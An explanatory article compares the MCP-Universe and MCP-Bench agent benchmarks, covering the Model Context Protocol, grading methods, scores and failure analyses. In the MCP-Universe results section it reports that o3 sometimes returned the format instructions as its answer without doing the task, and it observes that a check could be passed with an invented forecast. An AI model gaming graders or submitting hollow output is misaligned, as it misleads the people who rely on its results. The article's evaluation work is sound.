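# MCP-Universe and MCP-Bench: testing AI agents on real Model Context Protocol servers

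## What do the two benchmarks test, and why use live servers?

MCP-Universe and MCP-Bench are benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that can use outside software as well as produce text. Both appeared in August 2025. Salesforce AI Research made MCP-Universe, and Accenture's Center for Advanced AI made MCP-Bench with researchers at UC Berkeley. In both, the agent must complete tasks such as finding places on a map or gathering evidence about a cancer mutation. It does this through working servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

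The best-known result from each benchmark is for GPT-5, a 2025 model that was OpenAI's newest at the time. On MCP-Universe, GPT-5 fully solved 43.72% of the tasks. On MCP-Bench, its overall score was 0.749, which is an average of graded qualities on a scale from 0 to 1, not the share of tasks solved. MCP-Bench doesn't report that share, but it does report how often an agent's individual requests to a tool run without error (99.1% for GPT-5).

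The MCP-Universe figure also varies slightly between versions of the paper. The version for a 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reports that GPT-5 solved 44.16% of the 231 tasks, or 102 instead of 101. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) published *MCP-Bench* at ICLR, another such conference, after presenting it at NeurIPS in 2025.

### The Model Context Protocol

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an assistant to read from a code repository and a company database had to write a separate connector for each. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) gives this duplicated work as the reason for a common standard. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. Once someone has written an MCP server for a data source, any application that supports the protocol can use it.

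Use of the protocol has since grown fast. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, and the email service Resend had passed a million calls in a month, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The foundation promotes the protocol and gives no absolute total for ChatGPT. It also acknowledges that usage counts cannot show where calls fail, which is roughly what a benchmark has to measure.

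The official overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), distinguishes a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet. The client is the part of the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients. Servers can also supply documents and prompt templates, but the two benchmarks focus on tools.

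Each tool comes with a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the parameters the tool accepts and their types. A model using a tool for the first time has little other information about it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024), the part of the specification that covers all this, uses a weather lookup as its example. Suppose a user asks whether to take a coat in New York:

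1. The client asks the weather server for its tools. The server lists one, `get_weather`, whose schema has a single required parameter: `location`, a piece of text holding a city name or zip code.
2. The host gives the model this listing along with the user's question.
3. The model produces a tool call, made of the name `get_weather` and the parameter `location` with the value "New York".
4. The client sends the call to the server, and the server returns a short text: 72°F, partly cloudy.
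5. The host adds that text to the conversation. The model reads it and tells the user to leave the coat at home.

Even this small exchange can go wrong in several ways. The model might name a tool that does not exist, supply a number where the schema requires text, or send a well-formed request for the wrong city. Software can catch the first two mistakes automatically. The third produces no error message, because the server returns a correct weather report for a city the user did not ask about.

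The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from execution errors, such as a weather service hitting its usage limit. Client software catches protocol errors, so the model may never see them, but execution errors do reach the model. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal to change the protocol, points out that a model can repair a bad call only if the error text enters its context, the text it can see. The proposal would therefore have servers report invalid parameters as execution errors.

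### The agent loop

Benchmark tasks usually need many tool calls, unlike the coat question, which needs one. The agent often cannot choose the next call until it has read the result of the previous one. So the model runs in a loop, choosing a tool call and reading the result, until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The agent framework, the software that prompts the model, passes on its tool calls and manages its context, runs this loop. MCP does not specify how the loop works. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, the standard covers only the exchange of context and leaves the use of the model to the application.

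One of the simplest frameworks is ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought, then an action, and then receives an observation, which is whatever the tool returned. In the paper's notation, an agent at step $t$ has a context $c_t$ of everything it has done and seen so far, and it picks its next action from a set $A$. ReAct enlarges that set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A thought is an action from $L$. It doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation, but it is added to the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \text{thought})$, so the agent can use it when choosing its next action. For example, an agent planning a trip might write that the forecast it just fetched covers only today, and that it still needs the forecast for the weekend.

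How much the thoughts help depends on the task. Yao and colleagues tested Google's PaLM-540B model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. It answered 27.4% correctly with thoughts and 25.7% without them. Reasoning alone, with no access to Wikipedia, did slightly better, at 29.4%. The gain was far larger in the text game ALFWorld, where ReAct beat earlier agents trained on large numbers of examples by 34 percentage points. The paper also describes a failure typical of the method, in which the model gets stuck repeating the same thought and action.

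MCP-Universe ran nearly all its models in ReAct. MCP-Bench uses a related loop in which the agent can plan several tool calls at once. The loop shortens long results before adding them to the context and stops after at most 20 rounds. A score on either benchmark therefore depends on both the model and the framework, and the same model could do better or worse in another framework.

### Two ways to grade an agent

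An execution-based evaluator is a program that checks the agent's answer, or the state the agent left behind, against a correct value, so a confident tone doesn't raise the agent's score. If the task was to open an issue in a code repository, the program can query the repository to check whether the issue exists.

The method's weakness is its rigidity, since someone has to decide in advance what counts as correct. Yao and colleagues, for example, required an exact match with the stored answer. They read a random sample of 50 ReAct runs that had failed this check and judged that 29% had the right answer but did not match the label exactly. Test designers can write more forgiving checks, but the method still favours tasks with a definite answer.

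An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's work against a written rubric. It can assess a long report for which no single correct text exists, and it can give partial credit for a sensible plan that went wrong at the end. But the grade is itself a model output and can be wrong. Wang and colleagues, who use a judge, cite evidence that the order of the criteria in a rubric can affect the scores, so they shuffle the order five times and average the results. Averaging should remove much of the noise from ordering, but it won't correct a mistake that the judge makes all five times.

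There is also some evidence that LLM judges become less reliable over time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM Judges*, a Salesforce AI Research paper at ICLR 2026, reports that models trained specifically for grading do worse on questions they have not seen before. MCP-Bench's judge is o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, so the finding applies to it only indirectly.

### The case against earlier tests

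Earlier benchmarks had already tested agents with tools, including through MCP. *MCP-Universe*, from Salesforce, describes these benchmarks as too simple, with too little long-horizon reasoning and too few large, unfamiliar sets of tools. It also makes a more specific criticism of each of four predecessors.

The criticism that MCP-RADAR adapts older datasets seems fair, because a question written for a model without tools is not necessarily a good test of tool use. MCPEval and LiveMCPBench rely on LLM judges, and the objection to this is strongest when the right answer changes from day to day. An LLM judge cannot verify today's price for a flight unless someone supplies the price, and a program could then check the answer instead.

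The fourth benchmark the team criticizes is *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which relies on graphical interfaces only in part. It has 201 tasks in ten open-source desktop applications and ranks their difficulty by the number of steps a person would take on screen. But an agent can use the screen, MCP tools or both, and the grading doesn't depend on the screen. Instead, hooks in the applications' source code send a signal when, for example, a debugger stops at the right line. MCPWorld is better described as a test of desktop computer use in which agents can choose to use MCP. It was also fairly easy by the standards of the two later benchmarks, since an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 75.12% of the tasks.

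ToolBench offers 3,451 tools, but Wang and colleagues say that developers built most of them to work alone. The output of one seldom fits the input of another, so tasks involve either a few calls or chains that nobody would need in practice. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of BFCL v3, a function-calling test from Berkeley. The tools in τ-Bench fit together better, but there are only 28 of them, in two domains. MCP-RADAR and MCPEval use MCP, with 42 and 19 tools, but most of their workflows are short.

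Real MCP servers avoid this problem because developers usually design a server's tools to be used together. A scientific computing server, for instance, can load data, run matrix operations on it and plot the result. For MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues used o4-mini to find such chains of tools within and across 28 servers and write tasks based on them, which people then inspected. The servers cover a broad range of subjects, but the paper slightly overstates that range when comparing MCP-Bench with other benchmarks. It counts each server as a separate domain in that comparison, for a total of 28, but groups the same servers into eleven domains elsewhere.

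MCP-Bench also criticizes the instructions in earlier tests, which tend to spell out which tools to use and when, leaving the agent very little to plan. It therefore rewrites each task as the kind of request a colleague might send. In one, the user is trying to understand why melanoma patients with a mutation known as BRAF V600E become resistant to treatment. The user wants the most influential recent papers, the trials now recruiting, the latest reports of serious side effects and several other things, all with real paper IDs and trial numbers. The request is quite exact about what the user wants, but it mentions none of the 21 tools that the paper lists as useful for the task. The agent has to pick them out from a set that also includes more than 100 tools from ten distractor servers, which the task does not need.

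It is hard to see how a program could check a full answer to that request, which probably explains much of the difference between the two designs. The Salesforce team wanted to grade answers without using a model as judge, so it kept to tasks that a program can check. The Accenture team accepted a model as judge because it wanted open-ended requests.

| | MCP-Universe | MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | 11 | 28 |
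| Tools | 133 | 250 |
| Tasks | 231 | 104 |
| Who wrote the tasks | The research team | o4-mini, with human inspection |
| Kind of grade | Execution-based evaluators; share of tasks fully solved | LLM judge plus rule-based checks; average from 0 to 1 |

Both benchmarks use live servers. A live server returns what an agent would get in ordinary use, including very long results and current data, so the model cannot simply recall the answer from training. The drawback is that the test changes over time, and two runs a few months apart may not be quite the same. Flight prices change and repositories gain new issues, so MCP-Universe's evaluators have to look up the current answer for tasks like these. The tools can also change, and MCP has a notification for when they do.

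MCPWorld, by Yan and colleagues, runs each application in a sealed software container instead of using live servers, and restores the same saved data before every task. This makes runs much easier to repeat, but it requires access to the source code, which rules out most commercial services.

The argument about realism continued after the two benchmarks, and *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes existing MCP benchmarks as narrow, with tasks that mostly read information or need little interaction. The criticism about reading information fits the melanoma request, in which every step is a lookup. It fits MCP-Universe less well, because its tasks include repository management and 3D design, where the agent has to change something. The difference matters to anyone who plans to deploy an agent, because a bad change can damage the user's files, not just spoil a report as a bad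 lookup would.

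## How does MCP-Universe grade agents, and where did they fail?

MCP-Universe has 231 tasks in six domains. One or two main servers supply most of the tools in each domain.

| Domain | Main servers | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location navigation | Google Maps | 45 | Find a café about equally far, by driving time, from three homes in Singapore |
| Repository management | GitHub | 33 | Count the open bug reports in certain Google repositories and upload the counts as a file |
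| Financial analysis | Yahoo Finance | 40 | Work out the return on $25,000 of Microsoft shares held for two years |
| 3D design | Blender | 19 | Build a scene in which a ball always faces a control point |
| Browser automation | Playwright | 39 | Find the cheapest direct flight from Singapore to Beijing five days from now |
| Web searching | Google Search, Fetch | 55 | Identify a footballer from the goals he scored in several seasons |

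Four more servers (Notion, weather, date and calculator) play supporting roles.

*MCP-Universe* stretches the term "official" by applying it to most of its eleven servers. Salesforce, which made the benchmark, keeps five of them in its own code repository: Yahoo Finance, Blender, Google Search, weather and date. GitHub, Microsoft and Notion publish one each, and two more come from the MCP project. The share prices and search results are real, but Salesforce also controls the tool descriptions that models rely on to use its five servers.

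The agents' actions also have real effects. The *MCP-Universe* README strongly recommends using a separate GitHub account for testing, because an agent could damage the user's own repositories.

### From answer to grade

Each task is a file containing the question, the servers to connect, the required output format and a list of evaluators. An evaluator has three parts: a rule for extracting a value from the answer, a comparison and the correct value. In the README's tutorial example, the user asks for the weather in San Francisco. The rule `json -> get(city)` decodes the answer and extracts the city, which must equal "San Francisco". An agent could pass this check with an invented forecast, since grading by program catches only the errors that the evaluators were written to detect.

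The Salesforce team wrote 84 different evaluators, of three types:

- **Format evaluators** (4) check that the answer has the required structure.
- **Static evaluators** (32) compare it with a value that does not change, such as a footballer's goals in a past season.
- **Dynamic evaluators** (48) look up the correct value at the time of grading, such as the price of a future flight or the number of open issues in a repository.

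A task counts as solved only if the agent passes every check. If a task has $k$ checks, and $e_j$ is 1 when the agent passes check $j$ and 0 when it fails, then

$$\text{solved} = e_1 \times e_2 \times \dots \times e_k, \qquad \text{evaluator score} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_k}{k}$$

The success rate averages the first quantity over all tasks. The paper also reports the average of the second, which gives partial credit.

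### A drive from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur

In one location task, the user wants to drive from Merlion Park in Singapore to the Petronas Towers in Kuala Lumpur with exactly one stop. The stop must be a gas station or a restaurant with a user rating of at least 4.2, as close as possible to the geographic midpoint of the route. The agent has to report the stop's name and its Place ID, which is Google's identifier for a location. A sensible agent would go about it like this:

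1. Request the driving route from the Google Maps server.
2. Find the midpoint from the route's polyline, the series of coordinates that traces the road.
3. Search for gas stations and restaurants near that point.
4. Compare their distances and ratings, and pick one.
5. Return the name and Place ID in the required format.

The paper includes the code for an evaluator that checks what type of place a stop is. The evaluator takes the name and Place ID from the agent's answer and searches for the name on the same Google Maps server. The agent fails if no result has the same Place ID. Otherwise, the evaluator checks whether Google's categories for the place include a permitted type, such as a restaurant.

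This catches an invented Place ID or a hotel passed off as a restaurant, but it could also reject a good answer. The search uses only the name, so if the agent chose one branch of a large chain, Google might return other branches and the check would fail. The type check covers only part of the request, so grading the rest takes further checks on the number of stops, the distance from the midpoint and the rating. The task doesn't make clear whether the minimum rating applies to gas stations.

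Numerical checks can be just as strict. In the paper's finance example, the check recalculates the profit on an investment and allows an error of 50 cents. For the Microsoft task in the table, *MCP+* (Jwalapuram, Gotmare and colleagues), a later Salesforce project on long tool outputs, gives the two closing prices as 221.8166 and 421.4510 dollars, so the $25,000 grows to $47,499.94. An agent that rounded both prices to the cent before dividing would get $47,499.10 and fail under a 50-cent limit.

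### Tasks chosen to be hard

The team wrote the tasks by hand. They replaced any task that models could easily complete without the servers, or could consistently solve with them within five retries. Other team members then checked each task for feasibility, ambiguity and correctness.

MCP-Universe discarded tasks that models could do from memory, which makes sense in a test of tool use. But it also discarded tasks that they solved reliably with the tools, which removed the work agents were already good at. The remaining tasks aren't a sample of ordinary jobs, so GPT-5's 44% success rate doesn't mean it would have failed at more than half of those jobs.

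The filter may also have affected the ranking. Any model used for filtering is at a disadvantage, because the team removed the tasks it consistently solved.

### The scores of August 2025

MCP-Universe tested 16 models that were current at the time. GPT-5 came first, followed by xAI's Grok-4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Among open models, whose weights anyone can download, GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Z.ai did best.

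| Domain | GPT-5 | Grok-4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location navigation | 33.33% | 28.89% | 22.22% | 17.78% |
| Repository management | 30.30% | 12.12% | 12.12% | 9.09% |
| Financial analysis | 67.50% | 40.00% | 55.00% | 50.00% |
| 3D design | 52.63% | 26.32% | 26.32% | 26.32% |
| Browser automation | 35.90% | 41.03% | 38.46% | 15.38% |
| Web searching | 45.45% | 41.82% | 21.82% | 27.27% |
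| **All tasks** | **43.72%** | **33.33%** | **29.44%** | **24.68%** |

Repository management was the hardest domain for all four of these models, and the all-or-nothing rule is probably a large part of the reason. One task requires a new repository with three branches, a README with exact wording, a code file, a list of files to ignore, a script copied from someone else's repository and a pull request with a set title. A mistake in any of these can fail the whole task. Many finance tasks, by contrast, require a few figures and some arithmetic.

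The differences look more precise than they are. GPT-5 solved 101 of 231 tasks, so the standard error of its success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.437 \times 0.563}{231}} \approx 0.033$$

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 percentage points either way. GPT-5 could plausibly have scored anywhere from 37% to 50% on another 231 tasks written in the same way. Chance would not easily produce its lead of 24 tasks over Grok-4, but could easily produce Grok-4's lead of nine tasks over Claude.

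Scores for single domains are much noisier. One 3D design task is worth 5.3 points, and GPT-5's margin of error in that domain is about 22 points either way. The gap between its finance and repository scores is too large to be explained by noise, but most of the smaller gaps in the table could be.

The small difference between the two versions of the paper probably comes from GPT-5's reasoning effort. The *MCP-Universe* leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 43.72% with medium effort and 44.16% with high effort. At high effort it solved three more browser tasks and one more 3D design task, but three fewer location tasks. The two GPT-5 results were still the best on the leaderboard in November 2025.

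### Partial credit and failed checks

Claude passed more of the checks than Grok-4, with an average evaluator score of 50.61% against 49.01%, but its task success rate was almost four points lower.

An agent can have a higher evaluator score than another but solve fewer tasks if it spreads its mistakes across many tasks. For example, if there are two tasks with four checks each, an agent that passes three checks on each task has an evaluator score of 75% but solves neither. An agent that passes all four checks on one task and one on the other scores 62.5% but solves one task.

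The two averages also show how much partial credit each model earned on the tasks it failed. Claude got 21.17 points of its evaluator score from the 70.56% of tasks it did not solve, so it passed about 30% of the checks on those tasks, compared with about 24% for Grok-4. Some of this credit is for formatting, where Claude passed 98.29% of the checks and Grok-4 88.03%, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that Claude came closer to the right answer.

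The success rate is the better measure for someone who wants to hand over the whole job. It matters less when a person will review and finish the agent's work, because a nearly correct repository can still be useful to them.

The Salesforce team concludes that most failures lie in the content of the answers, not in their format:

| Model | Format checks passed | Static checks passed | Dynamic checks passed |
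|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.89% | 61.92% | 65.96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.29% | 61.92% | 54.74% |
| Grok-4 | 88.03% | 49.04% | 52.98% |
| o3 | 73.50% | 38.63% | 43.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.28% | 45.21% | 30.88% |

Claude almost never failed a format check but failed about four in ten of the other checks, so better formatting could hardly have helped it. GPT-5's percentages are consistent with totals of 117 format, 365 static and 285 dynamic checks, which would mean it failed 13 format checks and 236 static and dynamic checks combined.

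The conclusion is less certain for a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed nearly half of the format checks. If a program cannot decode an answer, it cannot extract its values either, so one formatting error may also count as several content failures. OpenAI's o3 sometimes copied the format instructions back as its answer without doing the task.

A failed check shows that an answer is wrong, but not why. MCP-Universe examines three possible causes of failure through experiments on GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 in selected domains.

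### Long tool outputs

Some servers return far more data than the agent needs. Google Maps can send details of many places at once, Playwright may send the full code of a web page, and Yahoo Finance sends a row of figures for every trading day in a period.

The ReAct prompt makes this worse because it repeats all earlier steps and results each time the model chooses an action. If the first of eight steps returns 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), that output appears in all seven later prompts, and the model reads 49,000 tokens from that result alone.

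The team added a second model call after each step to shorten the output. They instructed the model to extract everything relevant, keep the original structure where possible and use fewer than 500 words. This raised the success rates of both GPT-4.1 and Claude in location navigation, but had no effect or made results worse in browser automation and financial analysis.

The word limit may explain part of the failure in finance. Two years of share prices cover about 500 trading days, so a summary within the limit has to drop most of the prices. If the summariser isn't told which dates matter, it may drop the two prices the agent needs.

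Jwalapuram and colleagues later built MCP+, a filter that avoids this problem. It adds an `expected_info` parameter to every tool, in which the agent states what it is looking for. A cheaper model then extracts that information both by reading the tool's output directly and by writing a short program to search it. For the Microsoft task, this cut the output from about 7,000 tokens to about 200. In their tests on MCP-Universe's browser, finance and web search tasks, costs fell by up to 75% while performance stayed comparable.

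That result saves money, but it also gives reason to doubt that long outputs caused many of the failures. If they had, removing most of the text should have raised the scores. Alternatively, filtering may have helped on some tasks and introduced new mistakes on others.

The filter can introduce mistakes. *Get Started with Precision Context Management Using MCP+* (Norris and Jwalapuram, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many issues in a repository concern deployment. The filter shortened the result from 38,693 characters to about 2,588. The direct reading counted four such issues, and the program counted six. The agent receives both answers without the full text that would help it decide between them. Norris and Jwalapuram advise against filtering when an agent has to compare or analyse a whole document.

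### Unfamiliar tools

The models also made mistakes because they did not know how particular tools behaved. To get a share price from the Yahoo Finance server, an agent must enter different start and end dates. The models often entered the same date for both, a natural way to ask for one day's price, and the server returned an error.

The models don't seem entirely to blame for this. The schema describes both parameters as dates but doesn't state that they must differ. Yahoo Finance is one of the five servers in Salesforce's own repository, so the team could have added this requirement to the tool's description. But unclear documentation is common in real software, and a good agent should read the error and try again with a later end date.

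As a remedy, the team added an exploration phase in which the models could try out the tools freely before starting the task. The models then applied what they had learned to the task, using ReAct as before.

| | Browser automation | Financial analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Rose from 23.08% to 30.77% | No improvement on 40.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Fell from 38.46% | Rose from 55.00% to 62.50% |

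Each of the two gains was three tasks. The team ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes their output vary from run to run, so a change of three tasks could easily be luck. GPT-4.1 also gained nothing in finance, the domain where the date error occurred. The experiment gives little reason to think that exploration helps in general, though it's too small to rule that out.

### Extra servers

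For the main results, the team connected only the servers relevant to each task. This favours the agents, since people who use agents at work may leave many servers connected all the time. In another experiment, the team connected seven servers with 94 tools for every task.

Claude's success rate in location navigation fell from 22.22% to 11.11%, or from ten tasks to five. GPT-4.1 fell from 23.08% to 15.38% in browser automation and from 40.00% to 35.00% in finance. All three drops are in the expected direction, but they involve few tasks, and the team gives them as examples, so they may be among the clearer ones. MCP-Bench includes this difficulty in its standard test by adding distractor servers.

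Extra servers can do harm even if the agent never calls them. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on the cost of coding agents, explains that the names, descriptions and schemas of MCP tools take up space in the prompt at every model call. They also give the model more chances to pick the wrong tool.

The Salesforce team did not test a remedy for this. A common one since then is to load tool descriptions only when the agent asks for them. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) describes a version in which the agent starts with two tools, one that fetches the schema of a named tool and one that runs it, which together take up about 170 tokens. The paper reports that this approach cuts tokens by a factor of 85 to 160, although some of the systems it lists cut them by 85% to 99%, which is a factor of only about 7 to 100. These figures measure the length of the prompt. The agent still has to work out which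 tool to ask for, and a shorter prompt doesn't guarantee that it will choose the right one.

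## How does MCP-Bench grade agents, and what does its score mean?

Wang and colleagues used o4-mini both to write MCP-Bench's tasks and to judge the agents, so the scores depend on the quality of those tasks and judgments.

### How o4-mini writes a task

Each of the 104 tasks went through five steps:

1. o4-mini reads the descriptions of all the tools on one, two or three servers and looks for chains in which one tool's output feeds another. The melanoma task uses the servers BioMCP and Paper Search. On BioMCP, for example, `trial_searcher` finds clinical trials, and `trial_getter` needs a trial's registration number to fetch the details.
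2. It writes a detailed task around these chains. The prompt asks for as much complexity as possible. The task must include all the data the agent needs, and its dates must be relative ("the past three months") so that it doesn't go out of date.
3. It rates the task from 1 to 10 for solvability and for usefulness. Only tasks with at least 9 for solvability and 5 for usefulness survive.
4. It rewrites the task as a conversational request without tool names or steps, keeping any numbers that a calculation needs.
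5. People inspect the result for realism, for whether an agent can carry it out and for whether the analysis of the tool chains makes sense.

The usefulness threshold is low, since a 4 or 5 on o4-mini's rating scale means a task has limited practical value and is mostly an academic exercise. o4-mini also had to use every server in the group, which probably explains some odd requests. In one, a user asks for about ten medical calculations for a 60-year-old woman with diabetes, and then for nutrition facts about an apple and a banana. One of the three servers for that task was FruityVice, which provides only fruit data.

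The rewritten requests did not always follow the rules in the rewriting prompt. The prompt bans lists and platform names, but the melanoma request has six bullet points and mentions ClinVar, a database of genetic variants. An agent that recognises the name has a good hint about where to look.

Of the finished tasks, 56 need one server, 30 need two and 18 need three, which is two tasks for each server and each combination of servers. Every task has the ten distractor servers and the 20-round limit.

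### From nine measurements to one score

A program computes three rates from the log of tool calls:

$$\text{valid name rate} = \frac{\text{calls that name an existing tool}}{\text{all calls}}$$

$$\text{schema compliance} = \frac{\text{calls whose parameters fit the schema}}{\text{calls that name an existing tool}}$$

$$\text{execution success} = \frac{\text{calls that return a result without an error}}{\text{all calls}}$$

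The judge then rates six qualities from 1 to 10, which the benchmark rescales to a range from 0 to 1.

| Group | Quality | What the judge estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Task fulfilment | How much of the task the agent completed |
| Task completion | Information grounding | How many of its claims the tool outputs support |
| Tool usage | Tool appropriateness | How many of its tools suited the subtask |
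| Tool usage | Parameter accuracy | How many calls had correct and complete parameters |
| Planning | Dependency awareness | How many chains of dependent steps it handled properly |
| Planning | Parallelism and efficiency | Whether it avoided redundant calls and ran independent steps together |

The overall score is the plain average of four numbers: the mean of the three rates and the mean of each judged group. GPT-5's rates were 100.0%, 99.3% and 99.1%, which average 0.995. With its three group averages, this gives

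$$\frac{0.995 + 0.753 + 0.758 + 0.494}{4} = 0.750,$$

which matches the published 0.749 apart from rounding.

| Model | Three rates | Task completion | Tool usage | Planning | Overall score | Without the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.995 | 0.753 | 0.758 | 0.494 | 0.749 | 0.668 |
| o3 | 0.988 | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.476 | 0.715 | 0.625 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.968 | 0.671 | 0.676 | 0.453 | 0.692 | 0.600 |
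| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.995 | 0.615 | 0.680 | 0.435 | 0.681 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4o | 0.967 | 0.468 | 0.607 | 0.339 | 0.595 | 0.471 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.921 | 0.278 | 0.331 | 0.181 | 0.428 | 0.263 |

The three rates are near their maximum for every model, so they add between 0.23 and 0.25 to every overall score. An agent that made flawless calls but achieved nothing with them would still score at least 0.25. On the other three quarters of the score alone, GPT-5 gets about 0.67 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gets about 0.26. GPT-5's score is then two and a half times Llama's, compared with 1.75 times in the published results.

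The order of the models barely changes. Among the top seven, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B swap places. Wang and colleagues also tried other weightings and found essentially the same ranking. They describe the rates as a sanity check that helps distinguish a malformed call from a poor plan.

GPT-5's 0.749 does not mean that it solved 75% of the tasks, and nobody can work out from these averages how many it finished.

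*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a later benchmark, shows how much an average score can differ from a success rate. It checks each answer for expected factual claims, which gives both the average share of claims covered and a pass rate. Scale AI, which released the benchmark, lists GPT-5 with an average coverage of 61.75% but a pass rate of 44.50%. OpenAI's o3 had higher coverage, at 66.91%, but passed slightly fewer tasks (43.60%). Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, had 78.5% coverage and a 62.30% pass rate.

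### Instructions to be strict

The judge receives the conversational request, the agent's final answer, a summary of its tool calls and the list of available tools. It also receives the detailed task from step 2 and the analysis of the tool chains, neither of which the agent gets.

This can be unfair to the agent. If the rewriting dropped a requirement, the agent can lose points for omitting something the user never asked for. Wang and colleagues tell the judge that an agent may interpret the request differently and still be right, but they also require the judge to grade task completion and tool selection against the detailed version. The risk seems small for the melanoma request, which is quite specific, but an agent has to guess more when the request is vaguer.

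The instructions also push scores down. The judge should default to 4 or 5, expect most real-world work to score between 4 and 6, and re-examine anything it would score above 7. It may count work as perfect only if the agent chose the best tools, made no redundant calls and kept its output concise. A subtask completed correctly but with one redundant call therefore earns nothing, so even the task fulfilment score partly measures efficiency.

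Some of the judge's instructions conflict. A 20% defect rate gets a score of 7 in one example and 8 in several others. The judge must ignore verbosity but also treat long explanations as a defect unless the user requested them. Meanwhile, the agent's prompt tells it to write a comprehensive answer that highlights what each tool contributed.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5's 0.677 for task fulfilment reflects the judge's strictness as well as the quality of the work. Comparisons between models are safer, since the same instructions apply to all of them.

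### What the models scored

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, all available by August 2025. The eight with the highest overall scores had schema compliance between 98.8% and 99.9%. Llama 3.2 90B had the lowest compliance of the 20, at 85.0%.

A high execution success rate can still leave many failed calls in a long task. GPT-5 averaged 78.9 tool calls per task with a success rate of 99.1%, which works out to about 0.7 failed calls per task. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 155.6 calls with a success rate of 90.9%, or about 14 failed calls per task.

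More calls did not reliably bring better results. Llama 3.1 8B made the most calls of any model and used 17.3 rounds per task, but it came last. The second-place model, o3, made only 28.3 calls and used 6.3 rounds per task, compared with 9.2 rounds for GPT-5.

Planning was the weakest area for every model in the table above. GPT-5's lowest score among the six judged measures was 0.339, for parallelism and efficiency, and the highest score any model got on that measure was o3's 0.359. The rubric may partly explain these low scores, because it penalises both redundant calls and missed chances to run steps in parallel.

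Wang and colleagues also conclude that strong and weak models differ most in planning, but their tables only partly support this. GPT-5 led Llama 3.1 8B by 0.313 in planning, 0.427 in tool usage and 0.475 in task completion. The planning gap is the largest only as a ratio, because Llama's planning score was so low. The paper's text also lists GPT-5's dependency awareness score as 0.76, while the tables show 0.649 overall, 0.627 on single-server tasks and 0.676 on multi-server tasks.

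GPT-5 did equally well with one server and with several:

| Model | One server | Two or three servers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.749 | 0.750 | +0.001 |
| o3 | 0.720 | 0.710 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.702 | 0.649 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.590 | 0.520 | −0.070 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.438 | 0.415 | −0.023 |

As Wang and colleagues say, weak models generally scored lower when tasks involved more servers. But they count Qwen3-235B among the stable models, although its score fell more than twice as much as Llama 3.1 8B's. The tasks also differ, so the number of servers is not the only change.

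### How GPT-5's plans failed

To find out what lay behind the low planning scores, Wang and colleagues read GPT-5's single-server runs and sorted its planning failures by type.

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing and dependencies | 25.8% | Taking a later step before its prerequisite |
| Redundancy | 22.6% | Requesting the same information several times |
| Decomposition | 21.5% | Leaving out a necessary part of the task |
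| Parallelisation | 14.0% | Making independent calls one after another |
| State tracking and goals | 8.6% | Forgetting an earlier result or drifting from the requested output |
| Conditional logic | 7.5% | Following the wrong branch of an if–else instruction |

The paper doesn't give the number of failures, but the percentages would fit a total of 93. That is a small sample, so the differences between the three largest types could easily be due to chance.

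Redundancy and missed parallelisation make up 36.6% of the failures. They waste time and money, but the user may still get a correct answer. Sequencing, decomposition and conditional errors are more worrying, because an agent that skips a required check may reach a wrong conclusion without any tool reporting an error.

These runs leave out the 48 tasks that use two or three servers. Those tasks may also require an agent to carry a result from one server to another, and the breakdown doesn't measure how often GPT-5 failed to do that.

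### Testing the judge against people

Wang and colleagues generated 50 more tasks to test the grading. Three people rated their agreement with the judge's scores as 0 (none), 1 (partial) or 2 (full).

| Judge | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.48 |
| o4-mini, the standard judge | 1.43 |
| o4-mini without shuffling and averaging | 1.24 |
| o4-mini without the explicit rubric | 1.09 |
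| GPT-4o-mini | 0.95 |

The rubric and the shuffling both seem to help. An average of 1.43 is hard to translate into a rate of correct grades, because it could mean full agreement on 43% of the scores and partial agreement on the rest, or full agreement on about 71% and none on the rest. The annotators also knew the judge's score before they gave their opinion, which may have biased them towards it.

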